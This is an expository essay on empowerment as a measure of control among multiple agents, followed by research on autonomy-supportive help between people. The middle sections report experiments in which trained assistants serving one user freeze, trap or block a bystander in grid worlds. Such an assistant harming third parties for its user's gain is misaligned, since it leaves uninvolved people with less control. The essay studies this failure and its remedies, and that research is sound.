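Suppose A and P ride in a cart that can end up in any of four rooms, and both have controls. S is the room where the cart stops. If A and P choose their actions independently of each other, then

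I(A; S) + I(P; S) ≤ I(A, P; S) ≤ log₂(number of states)

The middle term is the information that both actions together carry about the room. It equals I(A; S) + I(P; S | A), where the second term is what P's action adds for an observer who already knows A's. Because the actions are independent, knowing A's action alone gives the observer no information about P's, but it can help the observer work out from the room what P did. I(P; S | A) is therefore at least as large as I(P; S), which gives the left inequality. The right inequality holds because the actions cannot carry more information about S than S contains.

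With four rooms, A and P have 2 bits to share. If A steers alone, it has both bits and P has none. If A chooses upstairs or downstairs and P chooses left or right, each has 1 bit, and P can gain more only if A gives some up. With sixteen rooms there are 4 bits, so each can have 2. P then has as much control as if it drove alone among four rooms. So a helper can give P more control without losing any of its own by making more places reachable, as long as P's controls affect which of them the cart goes to.

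When total empowerment is fixed, maximizing a weighted sum of the agents' shares tends to give everything to one side. The dungeon companion's reward had a weight of 0.5 on the player's empowerment and 0.2 on the companion's own. Each bit of empowerment that moves from A to P therefore adds 0.3 to the score, so A would hand over all the controls. If the weights were swapped, A would keep them all. If they were equal, A would be indifferent between sharing the controls and taking all of them.

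The limit depends on A and P acting independently. Suppose both watch the same coin and steer upstairs on heads and downstairs on tails. Either agent's action then reveals the floor, so each scores 1 bit. The sum is 2 bits, although there are only two floors, because it counts the same bit twice.

The sum is also wrong if a designer calculates the two capacities separately. For example, a staircase light has one switch at the bottom for A and one at the top for P. The light is on when exactly one switch is up (S = A XOR P). The table shows how much information the switches carry about the light when A and P use them in different ways.

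| A's switch | P's switch | I(A; S) | I(P; S) | I(A, P; S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up half the time, at random | Never moved | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Never moved | Up half the time, at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Up half the time, at random | Up nine times in ten, at random | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Up half the time, at random | Up half the time, at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

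A and P each have a capacity of 1 bit if the other leaves its switch alone. These are different situations, and the light can carry only 1 bit in total. When both flip their switches at random, neither has any influence alone, although together they determine the light completely.

The example of the key-holder at the four-door junction contains the same kind of double count. A and P each had 2 bits although there were only four rooms, because A's figure holds only if A uses its locks, and P's only if A doesn't. To find out how two agents share control, a designer has to calculate both figures from the same behaviour.

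### What coordination adds

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, studied shared control with a model from telecommunications, the multiple-access channel, in which several senders share one receiver. Two agents act at the same time, and both actions affect the environment's next state. The paper compares the total capacity, which is the most information the two actions can carry about that state if the agents act independently, with the joint capacity, which is the most they can carry if the agents may coordinate.

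In one example, each agent picks 0 or 1 and the environment registers only the sum. If both pick independently at random, the sum is 1 half the time and carries 1.5 bits of information about their actions. If they coordinate to pick the same number two thirds of the time, the sums 0, 1 and 2 become equally likely and the capacity rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The researchers sampled small channels of this type by computer and found that coordination never more than doubled the capacity, but they did not prove that this limit always holds.

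This gain belongs to the pair as a team. To coordinate, the agents need a common signal, such as a plan or a coin flip they can both see. Capdepuy and colleagues proved that if we subtract what the signal determines, the agents can transmit no more than they could without it. Coordination therefore gives them no extra choices independent of the signal.

A common signal can still help A and P share the available control. If they agree to work the staircase light on alternate days, each has full control half the time, an average of 0.5 bits. Without such an agreement, the most they can each get with equal influence is about 0.2 bits, because each one's switching interferes with the other's.

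Capdepuy and colleagues also placed two agents on a line of tiles, each of which can hold only one agent. An agent that tries to enter an occupied tile stays where it is, unless the other agent is moving out of the way. If both head for the same empty tile, one of them gets it at random. The table gives the capacity for both agents together, first without coordination and then with it.

| Moves available to each agent | Touching | One tile apart | Two tiles apart |
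|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 2 / 2 bits | 2 / 2 bits | 2 / 2 bits |
| Left, right, stay | 2.5 / 2.58 bits | 2.92 / 3 bits | 3.17 / 3.17 bits |

Whether two agents' options compete depends on how close the agents are and which moves they can make. When two agents with three moves each stand two tiles apart, their moves lead to nine different arrangements, and each agent has its full log₂ 3 bits of empowerment whatever the other does. When they touch, several pairs of moves leave them where they started, and only six arrangements are possible. If each agent has only two moves, neither loses any options even when they touch, because the four pairs of moves still lead to four arrangements.

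Capdepuy and colleagues expect agents that maximise their own empowerment to move apart or start coordinating, but they calculate limits and do not simulate either behaviour. Their analysis also covers only a single step from a fixed starting position, with agents that see the whole resulting state.

### Separate states in a coupled world

Shah and colleagues studied longer horizons and continuous movement. In their model, each agent tries to control its own state, such as the direction it is heading. Other agents' actions also reach that state and interfere with the agent's control, like a second conversation on a crossed telephone line. With one control and one sensor, an agent's empowerment in bits is

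½ log₂[1 + signal / (noise + interference)]

The signal is how strongly the agent's own actions can move its state. Suppose A's signal is 15 and the noise is 1. Without interference, A has 2 bits of empowerment. Interference of 4 from P's actions reduces this to 1 bit, and interference of 14 reduces it to half a bit. If A and P move apart, the interference falls for both and both gain, so they are not dividing a fixed total.

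How much interference A faces depends on how P acts, and vice versa. The program therefore adjusts each agent's mix of possible actions in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. This equilibrium may not be good for the group, because an agent loses nothing by interfering with others. Even with linear dynamics and bell-shaped distributions of noise and actions, the calculation is guaranteed to reach a single equilibrium only under further conditions.

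These mixes serve only to score a situation. When an agent chooses an action, it treats the other agents as passive for that moment. Shah and colleagues call an agent egoistic if it maximises its own empowerment and altruistic if it maximises another agent's.

#### Two pendulums and a tendon

In the smaller of their two experiments, an elastic tendon connects the tips of two pendulums. Each agent can twist only its own hinge, and its empowerment measures how well it can control its own angle over the next 1.3 seconds. The upright position offers high empowerment, as it did for Du and colleagues' single pendulum.

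When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger pendulum usually swung up and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the top together and have high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent had when the strengths were very unequal. Below a certain strength, neither pendulum swung up.

Shah and colleagues then made the right-hand agent altruistic and left the other egoistic. The left pendulum now reached the top over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not do so in the egoistic version. It needed less strength when its helper was stronger. The tendon was the same in both versions, so a stronger partner could hold the pendulum down or lift it depending on whose empowerment the partner maximised.

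In the egoistic version, the stronger agent held the weaker pendulum back as a side effect of trying to control itself. Neither agent was rewarded for dominating the other. Transfer empowerment would have directly rewarded the stronger agent for controlling its partner's angle, but Shah and colleagues did not test it.

#### A flock with and without a leader

The larger experiment used a standard model of flocking, in which agents move at constant speed and turn towards the average direction of their neighbours. In the ordinary model, the flock soon heads one way. Average empowerment falls as this happens, because when an agent tries to turn, its neighbours pull it back into line.

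Shah and colleagues let each of 125 agents also steer to maximise its own empowerment over its heading. Starting from random directions, the agents first formed shifting threads and then settled into two streams moving in opposite directions. The flock had almost no overall direction, and average empowerment stayed well above that of the ordinary flock. An agent near the border between the streams has neighbours pulling it both ways, so its own steering has more effect on its heading, which may partly explain why the arrangement lasts.

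The outcome seems to depend on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues contrast their result with earlier simulations by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep as many different views of their surroundings as possible within reach and formed a cohesive flock that headed in one direction. Agents in both studies kept their options open, but the options were defined differently.

In another run, 99 agents in a flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of a single leader, which maximised its own. The leader's empowerment rose, and it travelled against the flock while the other 99 lined up and gave up their own freedom of direction. Their reward did not count that freedom, so they would have given it up for even a tiny gain to the leader. The run therefore does not show that the leader's gain required so large a sacrifice.

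Not every agent in a flock competes with every other. Shah and colleagues measured how strongly one agent's actions affected another's future state in the flock of 125. The average effect was about 730 times weaker between agents 1.8 to 3.5 units apart than between closer ones, and practically zero at greater distances.

### Influence in both directions

When A and P exchange messages, each observes the other's actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the amount of information that passes from its observations into its actions. An agent that ignores everything it observes has a plasticity of zero. The definition treats an agent and its environment symmetrically, since each receives signals from the other and sends signals back, so an agent's empowerment equals the plasticity of its environment.

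If A's environment is P, then A's influence over P's replies equals P's responsiveness to A, or plasticity. When P followed A's whistle 90 percent of the time, both were 0.53 bits. Abel and colleagues give the example of a poker game, where a player with more chips can place a wider range of bets and is therefore more empowered, and the opponent has more to respond to.

To separate the two directions, they add up at each step what one side's signals reveal about the other side's next signal, beyond what the past already revealed. The two directions together make up all the information that the two series of signals share, and this cannot exceed what the signals can carry:

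A's influence on P + P's influence on A ≤ capacity of the exchange

Suppose A and P each send ten messages, and each message is "yes" or "no". A's influence on P and P's influence on A then add up to at most 10 bits. (The formula printed in the paper counts the ten steps as nine, apparently by mistake.) If A sends random messages and P copies them, A has all 10 bits of influence and P has none. If they take turns leading, each can have about half. With four possible messages, the limit doubles to 20 bits.

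Until an exchange reaches its limit, A and P can both gain influence over each other. At the limit, A can gain influence over P only by responding less to P. A reward for influence could then make A less responsive, even if A never restrained P in any other way.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension between control and learning with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing from it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something from it.

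The theorem assumes discrete time steps and finite numbers of possible actions and observations. It compares the two directions over the same period, so an agent can alternate between periods of high influence and high plasticity. The proof that an agent can reach the limit needs extra conditions, such as having no more possible actions than observations.

Like effective empowerment, the limit applies to what a particular agent and environment actually do, not to everything they could do. So if A always gives P the same order and P always obeys it, A's influence and P's plasticity are both zero.

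### When goals conflict

Measuring control in bits shows who can change an outcome, but not how much the change matters to anyone's goals. If A and P both want the cart to stop at the kitchen, P loses little when A steers. Stavrianos's 2021 post *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* uses a measure that takes goals into account. A player's POWER is the best expected reward the player could get if everyone else kept to their current strategy, averaged over the goals the player might have.

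In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number. The main theorem is that the players' POWER adds up to at least that number, and to exactly that number only at a Nash equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, so the rewards always add up to zero.

| Strategies | A's POWER | P's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
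| A picks at random, P always plays rock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both pick at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, if agents A and P both always play rock, either could win by switching to paper, so each has the power to win, even though they can't both win. If A improves its strategy by picking at random, P can no longer exploit A, so P's POWER drops to zero. A's POWER stays at 1 because P is still predictable.

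The proof generalises this. A player's POWER is at least the reward they expect from their current strategy, and equals it only if that strategy is a best response. The expected rewards add up to the constant, so the sum of POWER exceeds it whenever any player could do better by changing strategy. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as players grow more skilled. Two beginners at chess may each be able to beat the other's current play, whereas experts make fewer mistakes for each other to exploit.

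The theorem covers games in which all players act once, simultaneously and independently, and know how likely each combination of goals is. The players' rewards must add up to the same total for every combination of goals and actions. People and their assistants are rarely so completely opposed. Stavrianos's post on Turner's website carries a later warning against thinking of reward as an incentive, because in training it mainly shapes what an agent learns. The rewards in the theorem are best read as the players' goals.

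One reader objected that the result was obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves others less able to get what they want. Turner replied that he had at first expected the sum of POWER to be the same for all strategies, which the table shows is wrong.

At the other extreme, all players receive the same reward. Stavrianos suspected that each would then have as much POWER as in the best case, where everyone else does exactly what that player wants. This doesn't hold for all strategies. Suppose A and P each get 2 points if both move to a new house, 1 point if both stay in the old one, and nothing if they separate. If both stay, neither gains by moving alone, so they are at a Nash equilibrium where each has a POWER of 1, although 2 was possible and their interests don't conflict. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), describes the result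 for shared rewards as partial and only hypothesizes a general link between aligned goals and plentiful power.

POWER also leaves out a player's ability to change what the others choose, because it holds their strategies fixed. Turner's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. This driver gives up an option but gains control over the opponent, a kind of power Turner considered outside the scope of the work. Transfer empowerment does measure how much one driver's choice to keep or tear off the wheel changes where the other driver goes.

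## Effects on bystanders when an assistant empowers one user

A bystander is someone who shares the environment with an assistant and its user but whom the assistant isn't helping. An assistant can get in a bystander's way without being rewarded for it, much as the stronger pendulum held back the weaker one. For example, a nurse's robot may block a patient's path, and a program that books meeting rooms for a manager may leave none for the rest of the team.

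In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant maximises one person's empowerment. A later version, written with Claire Jie Zhang and retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a theorem and a larger test.

### Measuring a bystander's loss

Let A be the assistant, P its user and B the bystander. A's reward is P's effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps discounted. B can act too, but nothing that happens to B affects A's reward. To measure the effect on B, the researchers calculate B's effective empowerment over the same kind of run, J_B, once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant:

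D_B = J_B(reference) − J_B(trained)

If D_B is positive, the trained assistant disempowers B. The reference in their tests is an assistant that acts at random.

Suppose P and B both use the four-door junction, and B picks each door equally often. With the reference assistant, B has 2 bits on every visit. The trained assistant moves boxes out of P's way and leaves them against two of the doors, so B has only 1 bit on each visit. Over ten visits, ignoring discounting, D_B is 10 bits.

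Older measures of side effects are often based on which states remain reachable, so they can miss a loss of control. If A carried B from room to room, B might still visit all four rooms, but D_B would reflect B's full loss of control.

### What the trained assistant is compared with

Whether the assistant A counts as disempowering the bystander B depends on the reference behavior used for comparison. Suppose B's empowerment averages 2 bits when A stands idle, 1.2 bits when A shoves boxes at random, and 1.5 bits when A is trained to help its user. B then has 0.5 bits less with the trained assistant than with an idle one, but 0.3 bits more than with a random one. Now suppose a box has already shut B in. B has no empowerment if A stays idle, but averages, say, 0.4 bits if A moves at random, because A sometimes knocks the box aside. Compared with random behavior, a trained assistant that ignores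 B counts as disempowering it, although A did nothing to B. Using random behavior as the reference can therefore hide careless harm and count a failure to help as harm.

Similar problems arise in research on side effects. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) describes an agent that compares the world with how it was when the agent started running, which gives it an incentive to undo changes that other people make. If A had to keep B's empowerment at its starting level, A might stop B from walking into a dead end.

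An impact penalty that compares the outcome with a world where assistant A never acted gives A an incentive to undo its own work afterwards. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses when this is desirable. We would want A to pull a box back out of bystander B's corridor, but not to push the boxes back around user P. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment removes the incentive, but it also leaves A with no reason to clear the corridor once it has blocked it.

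Doing nothing can also harm bystanders. A robot parked in a doorway blocks B by staying there. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) note in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that an agent is not penalized for side effects that would also follow from inaction. They suggest using a more sensible default for each task, such as following the road for a car, but acknowledge that this is hard to define in general.

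D_B is an average, so it can also hide large losses that occur in only a few runs. Suppose A locks B in during one run in ten, which reduces B's empowerment by 2 bits, and increases it by 0.3 bits in each of the other nine. B gains 0.07 bits on average, so A does not count as disempowering B. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) considers an agent in a room that a person has a 10 percent chance of entering, and argues for comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened in that particular case.

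### The theorem

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* defines a trade-off action as one that raises P's long-run empowerment by at least δ_P and lowers B's by at least δ_B, compared with what the reference assistant would achieve from the same state. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference would, with later steps counting for less. Let ε be the most that B can gain from everything else the trained assistant does. The theorem is then

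if η · δ_B > ε, then J_B(trained) < J_B(reference)

A disempowers B if B's losses from actions that help P outweigh B's gains elsewhere. Suppose A takes three extra actions that help P, and each reduces B's empowerment by at least 0.4 bits, so B loses at least 1.2 bits in total. If B can gain at most 1 bit elsewhere, A disempowers B. If B could gain 1.5 bits, the theorem doesn't determine whether it does.

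The inequality doesn't include the gain to the user, P, since the bystander, B, would be just as badly off if the action did nothing for P. That gain still matters because it explains why an assistant trained to help P would keep choosing actions that leave B worse off.

The product η · δ_B is also not a count of the bits B loses. Each loss already includes the action's later effects, so if A blocks a corridor and keeps it blocked, summing the losses over successive steps counts some bits more than once. A designer also has to know how the trained assistant behaves to calculate η, so the theorem is more useful for explaining how disempowerment happens than for predicting it in a new setting.

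### Four hundred small grids

The test suite, Disempower-Grid, puts A, P and B on a grid with walls and boxes. P and B are programs that each plan a path to a goal square, earn one point on arrival, and then get a new random goal. Neither can pass through a box. One program's points don't depend on the other's, so any conflict between them comes from sharing the space. A trains for 1.25 million time steps while P and B keep fixed policies.

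The researchers generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four versions of the assistant. They trained one assistant to maximise P's empowerment, without showing it either goal, and another to get P to its goal. The second represents assistance by goal inference, but according to the appendix it can see P's goal and so doesn't have to infer it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered B.

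| What A can do | Rewarded for P's empowerment | Rewarded for P reaching its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze B | 27% | 96% |

Across all four versions, the total is 157 of 400 layouts for the first assistant and 264 for the second, so knowing what P wanted did not protect B. The gaps of five or six points in the first two rows are small for samples of 100, but the gaps in the other two rows are not. With the empowerment reward, the most capable assistants did the least harm, possibly in part because an assistant without a body can't block anyone's path.

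These rates depend heavily on how the layouts are generated. The program starts P hemmed in by boxes and keeps the remaining boxes away from B's shortest path, so P has a lot to gain and B has a lot to lose. The grid has only 25 squares, which leaves little room for the boxes moved away from P. The rates show that disempowerment can happen without a specially designed room, but they aren't estimates of how often a household robot would get in a visitor's way.

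The program also calculates a simpler quantity than the one in the definition. An agent that always follows its planned path could have low effective empowerment even with nothing in its way, so the program gives each possible first move equal probability and has everyone move at random after that. It then calculates how much information the first move gives about where the agent ends up.

Suppose B stands in a corridor one square wide and can try to move in four directions or stay put. Over one step, its five actions lead to only three squares, which gives about 1.4 bits. A box on one side reduces this to 0.7 bits, and a second box on the other side reduces it to zero. The method detects obstacles like these well, but because it simulates A as moving at random, it would miss much of the harm from an assistant that stepped in front of B whenever B tried to pass.

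### Why one assistant froze the bystander

The gap between 27 and 96 percent appeared when A could freeze B. The assistant that served P's goal used this power. The researchers hypothesise that the two assistants differed in how they modelled B. The goal-directed assistant learned from B's real behaviour, and B can block P while heading somewhere, so freezing B helps P. The other assistant's reward treated B as moving at random, which made B seem less of an obstacle.

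If this is right, a more accurate model of B could make the empowerment-maximising assistant worse for B. One could test this directly by replacing the random moves in the calculation with B's real policy and changing nothing else.

However, B's random movement can also give the assistant a reason to freeze B, because a B that wanders close to P adds noise that can lower P's empowerment. In the first version of the paper, an assistant rewarded only for P's empowerment learned to freeze B for four time steps at a time in a hand-designed layout, and it used the action more often as training went on. The 27 percent figure may therefore depend on the layouts as well as the reward.

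### Four ways to lose options

Freezing is one of four forms of disempowerment that the researchers observed. In another, A sits on B's goal. B can't score while A stays there, but its empowerment can remain almost unchanged. If B could otherwise reach sixteen squares equally easily, losing one reduces its empowerment from log₂ 16 to log₂ 15, a loss of about 0.09 bits.

An assistant can also create a bottleneck. In a hand-designed layout from the first version, the assistant pushed a box to one side and shut the bystander in a hallway. The user gained from this, but would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box. The assistant could have pulled the box back later but never did, because it got no reward for the bystander's freedom. Without the ability to pull, the assistant helped the user less but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree.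 Limiting what an assistant can do may therefore make it less helpful without preventing the harm.

In the remaining form, A leaves B trapped. The choice of baseline matters most here because, if A did not cause the trap, B is worse off only compared with having an assistant that would sometimes have opened it.

### Rewarding the sum

An obvious remedy is to add B's empowerment to A's reward, so that A maximises J_P + J_B. The researchers call this joint empowerment and credit van der Heiden and colleagues, whose own measure of that name was not a sum. An earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), presented multi-agent extensions as a way to empower one person without harming another. It gave caregiving as a motive, since a carer often wants to support someone's general autonomy and other family members may be in the same room.

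The researchers tested the sum on 110 layouts. In 106 of these, or 96 percent, an assistant rewarded only for P's empowerment had disempowered B. This is far above the 56 percent for the same abilities in the main test because the 110 layouts were all versions of the hallway. The walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same, and only the positions of the goals and of a key that an agent had to collect first varied, so nearly every version had the same bottleneck. The four exceptions all had the goal in the hallway, where A could not push the box across. The criterion was also broad, requiring only that P's average empowerment rose and B's fell between the first five and last five rounds of training. The 106 layouts are best read as one case of disempowerment that persists when the goals move.

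With the summed reward, B's empowerment rose in 52 percent of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The appendix to the first version reverses these shares, reporting a rise in 51 layouts and continued disempowerment in 55. On average, B's empowerment was only 2.08 percent higher than with a random assistant in the first group and 0.59 percent lower in the second. Because the researchers sorted the layouts by outcome before testing each group, a significant rise in the first group is not surprising. There is stronger evidence that the summed reward returned B's empowerment to roughly the level it would have had with a random assistant.

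Across the 106 layouts, P earned significantly less reward than with an assistant devoted to P alone, and B earned significantly more. In the original hallway, both still did better than with a random assistant, so P lost only part of the benefit of being helped. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* leaves open whether an assistant should make this trade-off, since that depends on whose interests it is supposed to serve.

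### Weights and crowds

Equal weights are only one choice. If A maximises J_P + λJ_B, it will take an action that raises P's empowerment by 1 bit and lowers B's by half a bit whenever λ is below 2, so a plain sum still allows it to disempower B. If P gains only 0.3 bits, A will refuse once λ exceeds 0.6. If P gains nothing, as with the box in the hallway, any positive λ is in principle enough to stop A. Trying several weights would show how much of B's loss A could avoid with little loss to P, but the researchers report only the equal sum.

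A designer could also let A do whatever most empowers P, as long as B keeps at least as much empowerment as it would have had under the reference. This protects B without requiring A to increase B's empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* considers similar limits on overall human power and warns that there may be no available policy that satisfies them.

An earlier system considered only the empowerment of people who were not its users. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a robot that moves among pedestrians and is rewarded for their empowerment, calculated from a map of the occupied space around each person. The aim was to disturb people as little as possible on their way to their own goals.

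An assistant (A) with one user (P) and many bystanders is harder to design. If A maximized an equally weighted sum of everyone's empowerment on a hospital ward with twenty bystanders, it would give each bystander 0.2 bits (4 bits in total) rather than give P 3 bits. Averaging over the bystanders keeps P important but makes each bystander count for very little, so A could take 2 bits from one bystander in exchange for anything above 0.1 bits for P. The first version of the paper adds that A would have to know which actions each bystander has available, which is difficult in practice.

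In Heitzig and Potham's reward, ξ controls how much extra protection the least powerful get. They prove that if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

then no gain to k other people, who start with 1 bit each, can make up for taking one person from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 1, this protects a person against only one other. If two others would each rise above 2 bits, the reward favours taking away the person's last choice. With twenty others, a rise from 1 bit to about 1.08 bits each is enough. To rule this out for twenty people, ξ has to be at least log₂ 21, or about 4.4.

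The reward also treats everyone alike, so P would have no special claim on its own assistant. But Heitzig and Potham expect a robot with this reward to be especially reluctant to give one person the means to harm others, though they have not analysed this formally. An assistant that counts only P's empowerment has no such reluctance. If P could use a key to lock B's door, A would have a reason to give P the key as long as it gave P any additional control.

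### Bystanders who respond

Real bystanders would complain, move the box themselves, or go another way. Yang and colleagues kept B's policy fixed to find out whether disempowerment arises in the simplest case, and they leave adaptation to later work. Adaptation could reduce the harm, but it could also prolong it. If B stops trying the hallway because it has been blocked so often, B's effective empowerment stays low even on days when the hallway is clear, whereas channel capacity would recover as soon as A moved the box.

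*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* allows people's behaviour to depend on what they have seen a robot do, but does not assume that they know its policy. With such a model, A could account for B giving up on the hallway. The paper does not examine how much people can affect one another's ability to reach their goals, which would matter if B responded by getting in P's way.

### Bystanders to language-model assistants

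*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of language-model assistants that were organised around one user but came to involve other people. Some of these people also used the assistant, while others only had their speech or personal details recorded by it. The usual chat format labels all human input as coming from a single "user", which makes it easy to confuse one person with another. The review included only studies that identified a risk, so it does not show how common such problems are.

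Several of the risks that Chen and colleagues describe concern information, and these may not show up as losses of empowerment or may even show up as gains. If an assistant infers something sensitive about a guest, the guest can still do everything they could before, at least until someone acts on that inference. If the assistant mistakes the guest's words for an instruction from its user, the user loses control and the guest gains influence over what happens next, so D_B could be negative.

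## Autonomy-supportive and controlling help between people

Nurses, parents and teachers face much the same choice as the assistant that could either take a wheelchair user to any room or build ramps. Their help can leave a person more or less able to manage alone, and it can follow or override the person's wishes. Psychologists have studied both distinctions, but they usually measure motivation, health and skill rather than how many outcomes a person can bring about.

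### Support and pressure

Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, holds that people need to feel that their actions are their own. It distinguishes two broad kinds of motivation, autonomous and controlled, which *Internalization of Mastery Goals* explains in the context of schools. A pupil's motivation is autonomous if she studies because the subject is fun or matters to her, and controlled if she studies to satisfy someone's demands or to avoid guilt. Guilt counts as control even when nobody is threatening her, because she experiences the goal as imposed.

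Autonomy-supportive help encourages the first kind of motivation. The helper offers choices, listens, tries to see the other person's point of view, and gives reasons for what has to be done. Controlling help pressures people into things they would not freely do. In parents, it includes putting obedience first, using rewards to steer a child, and allowing few choices. According to *Longitudinal Association between Maternal Autonomy Support and Controlling Parenting and Adolescents’ Depressive Symptoms*, autonomy support and control are separate dimensions, so a parent can show both. For example, a father who let his son choose an instrument and then paid him for every hour of practice would be both supportive and controlling.

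Researchers can therefore count the two kinds of behaviour separately. *Using physical education to promote out-of school physical activity*, the plan for a randomised trial in schools, describes a checklist for lesson observers. They record how often the teacher gives instructions, praises pupils and deals with misbehaviour, and whether each instance is supportive or controlling. Explaining the reason for an activity and linking it to exercise outside school count only as support.

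Observers assessing parents of adolescents look for patience, encouragement, and interest in the young person's feelings and decisions. A parent can still set limits, but *Balancing boundaries* notes that an autonomy-supportive parent explains them clearly and respectfully. In medicine, raters can listen to recorded consultations for similar behaviour from doctors, such as asking for the patient's view, setting out the options, and recommending a treatment without pressing for it.

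### Tools and solutions

Arie Nadler, a social psychologist at Tel Aviv University, distinguished autonomy-oriented help, which gives people the tools to solve a problem themselves, from dependency-oriented help, which gives them the full solution (*Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations*, 2002). His terms resemble those of self-determination theory, but the distinction is different. A physiotherapist who threatens to stop coming unless a patient practises walking is giving autonomy-oriented help in a controlling way. A daughter who cooks for her mother at her mother's request is giving dependency-oriented help, but not in a controlling way.

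Nadler focused mainly on groups of unequal status. Tools can help the lower-status group catch up, while solutions leave the gap unchanged or widen it because the recipients don't learn to manage without the helpers. A high-status group that wants to keep its advantage can therefore be generous and still prefer to give solutions. Nadler expected this preference to be strongest when the group felt its status was threatened.

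He expected the lower group's response to depend on how it saw the inequality. People who regard it as legitimate and stable have little reason to refuse a full solution. Those who think it is unjust and could change will tend to refuse help, accept only tools, or accept help only as part of a long exchange in which they also give. Some will need the help too badly to refuse it.

When he published the model, Nadler acknowledged that nobody had tested its predictions directly. His indirect evidence included a study in which Canadians opposed autonomy-oriented help for immigrants they saw as economic competitors. He also stressed that people have other motives for helping, including empathy.

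Later experiments with Israeli high school students supported part of the account. Students in a high-status group who thought the other group might catch up gave it dependency-oriented help. When the researchers first drew attention to an identity both groups shared, the students offered autonomy-oriented help instead. Halabi, Dovidio and Nadler (2008) found that, among 99 Jewish participants, those who more strongly favoured hierarchy between groups offered Arab students less help.

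Status can affect individuals in a similar way. Summarising research by Nadler and Lily Chernyak-Hai, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) warned that people tend to give less useful help to those who need it more. It advised anyone seeking help to ask for practical guidance instead of a quick fix. A helper may offer the quick fix without wanting to keep anyone down, because they assume a low-status person could not use the guidance.

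A helper that keeps its status this way gains something like the key-holder's position at the four-door junction. The recipients get what they need for as long as the helper provides it. But Nadler's helpers want to stay ahead of the recipients, which is different from wanting to control what they do. A group could keep its lead by giving solutions without conditions.

### A plant and a film night

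The best-known experiment on control in old age took place in a Connecticut nursing home. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that some of the residents' frailty came from having almost no decisions to make and might be reversible.

In a talk on the fourth floor, the home's administrator stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves. Each resident could choose a plant to look after and decide whether to see a film and on which of two evenings. In a talk on the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. These residents also got plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff decided which evening each resident would see the film.

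Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents were more alert and active and reported greater well-being. On the overall ratings, 93 percent of them had improved, compared with 21 percent on the second floor. Such large differences after one talk, a plant and a film are interesting, but they are also a reason for caution.

The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* counts only 45 of the 91 residents on the two floors as respondents, a non-response rate of 51 percent. The researchers chose floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a talk to each. But with only one floor in each condition, a kinder nurse or a sunnier lounge on one floor could have produced the same result. Mike Hall, a software engineer and podcaster, makes this criticism in *Hotels and houseplants*, along with a more serious one about the follow-up.

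Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents on the fourth floor had died (15 percent), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second (30 percent). The researchers first reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference. Chance alone would produce a score at least that far from zero less than twice in a thousand such studies. They then corrected the score to 1.73, called the result only marginally significant and asked for a more cautious interpretation. At 1.73, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 8 percent of the time.

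Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, but the data do not establish that either. A simple calculation from the death counts gives a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a death rate about 2 percentage points higher on the fourth floor to one about 32 points lower. Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the residents as if the researchers had assigned them one by one. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence on whether having more control helps people live longer. Hall counted more than 900 citations of the follow-up paper and possibly as few as three of the correction.

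*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence and Self-Esteem* describes a similar experiment with 14 residents in each group. A study this small is more likely than not to miss an effect smaller than about three quarters of a standard deviation. The experiment could not show how much of the original result was due to the particular floors.

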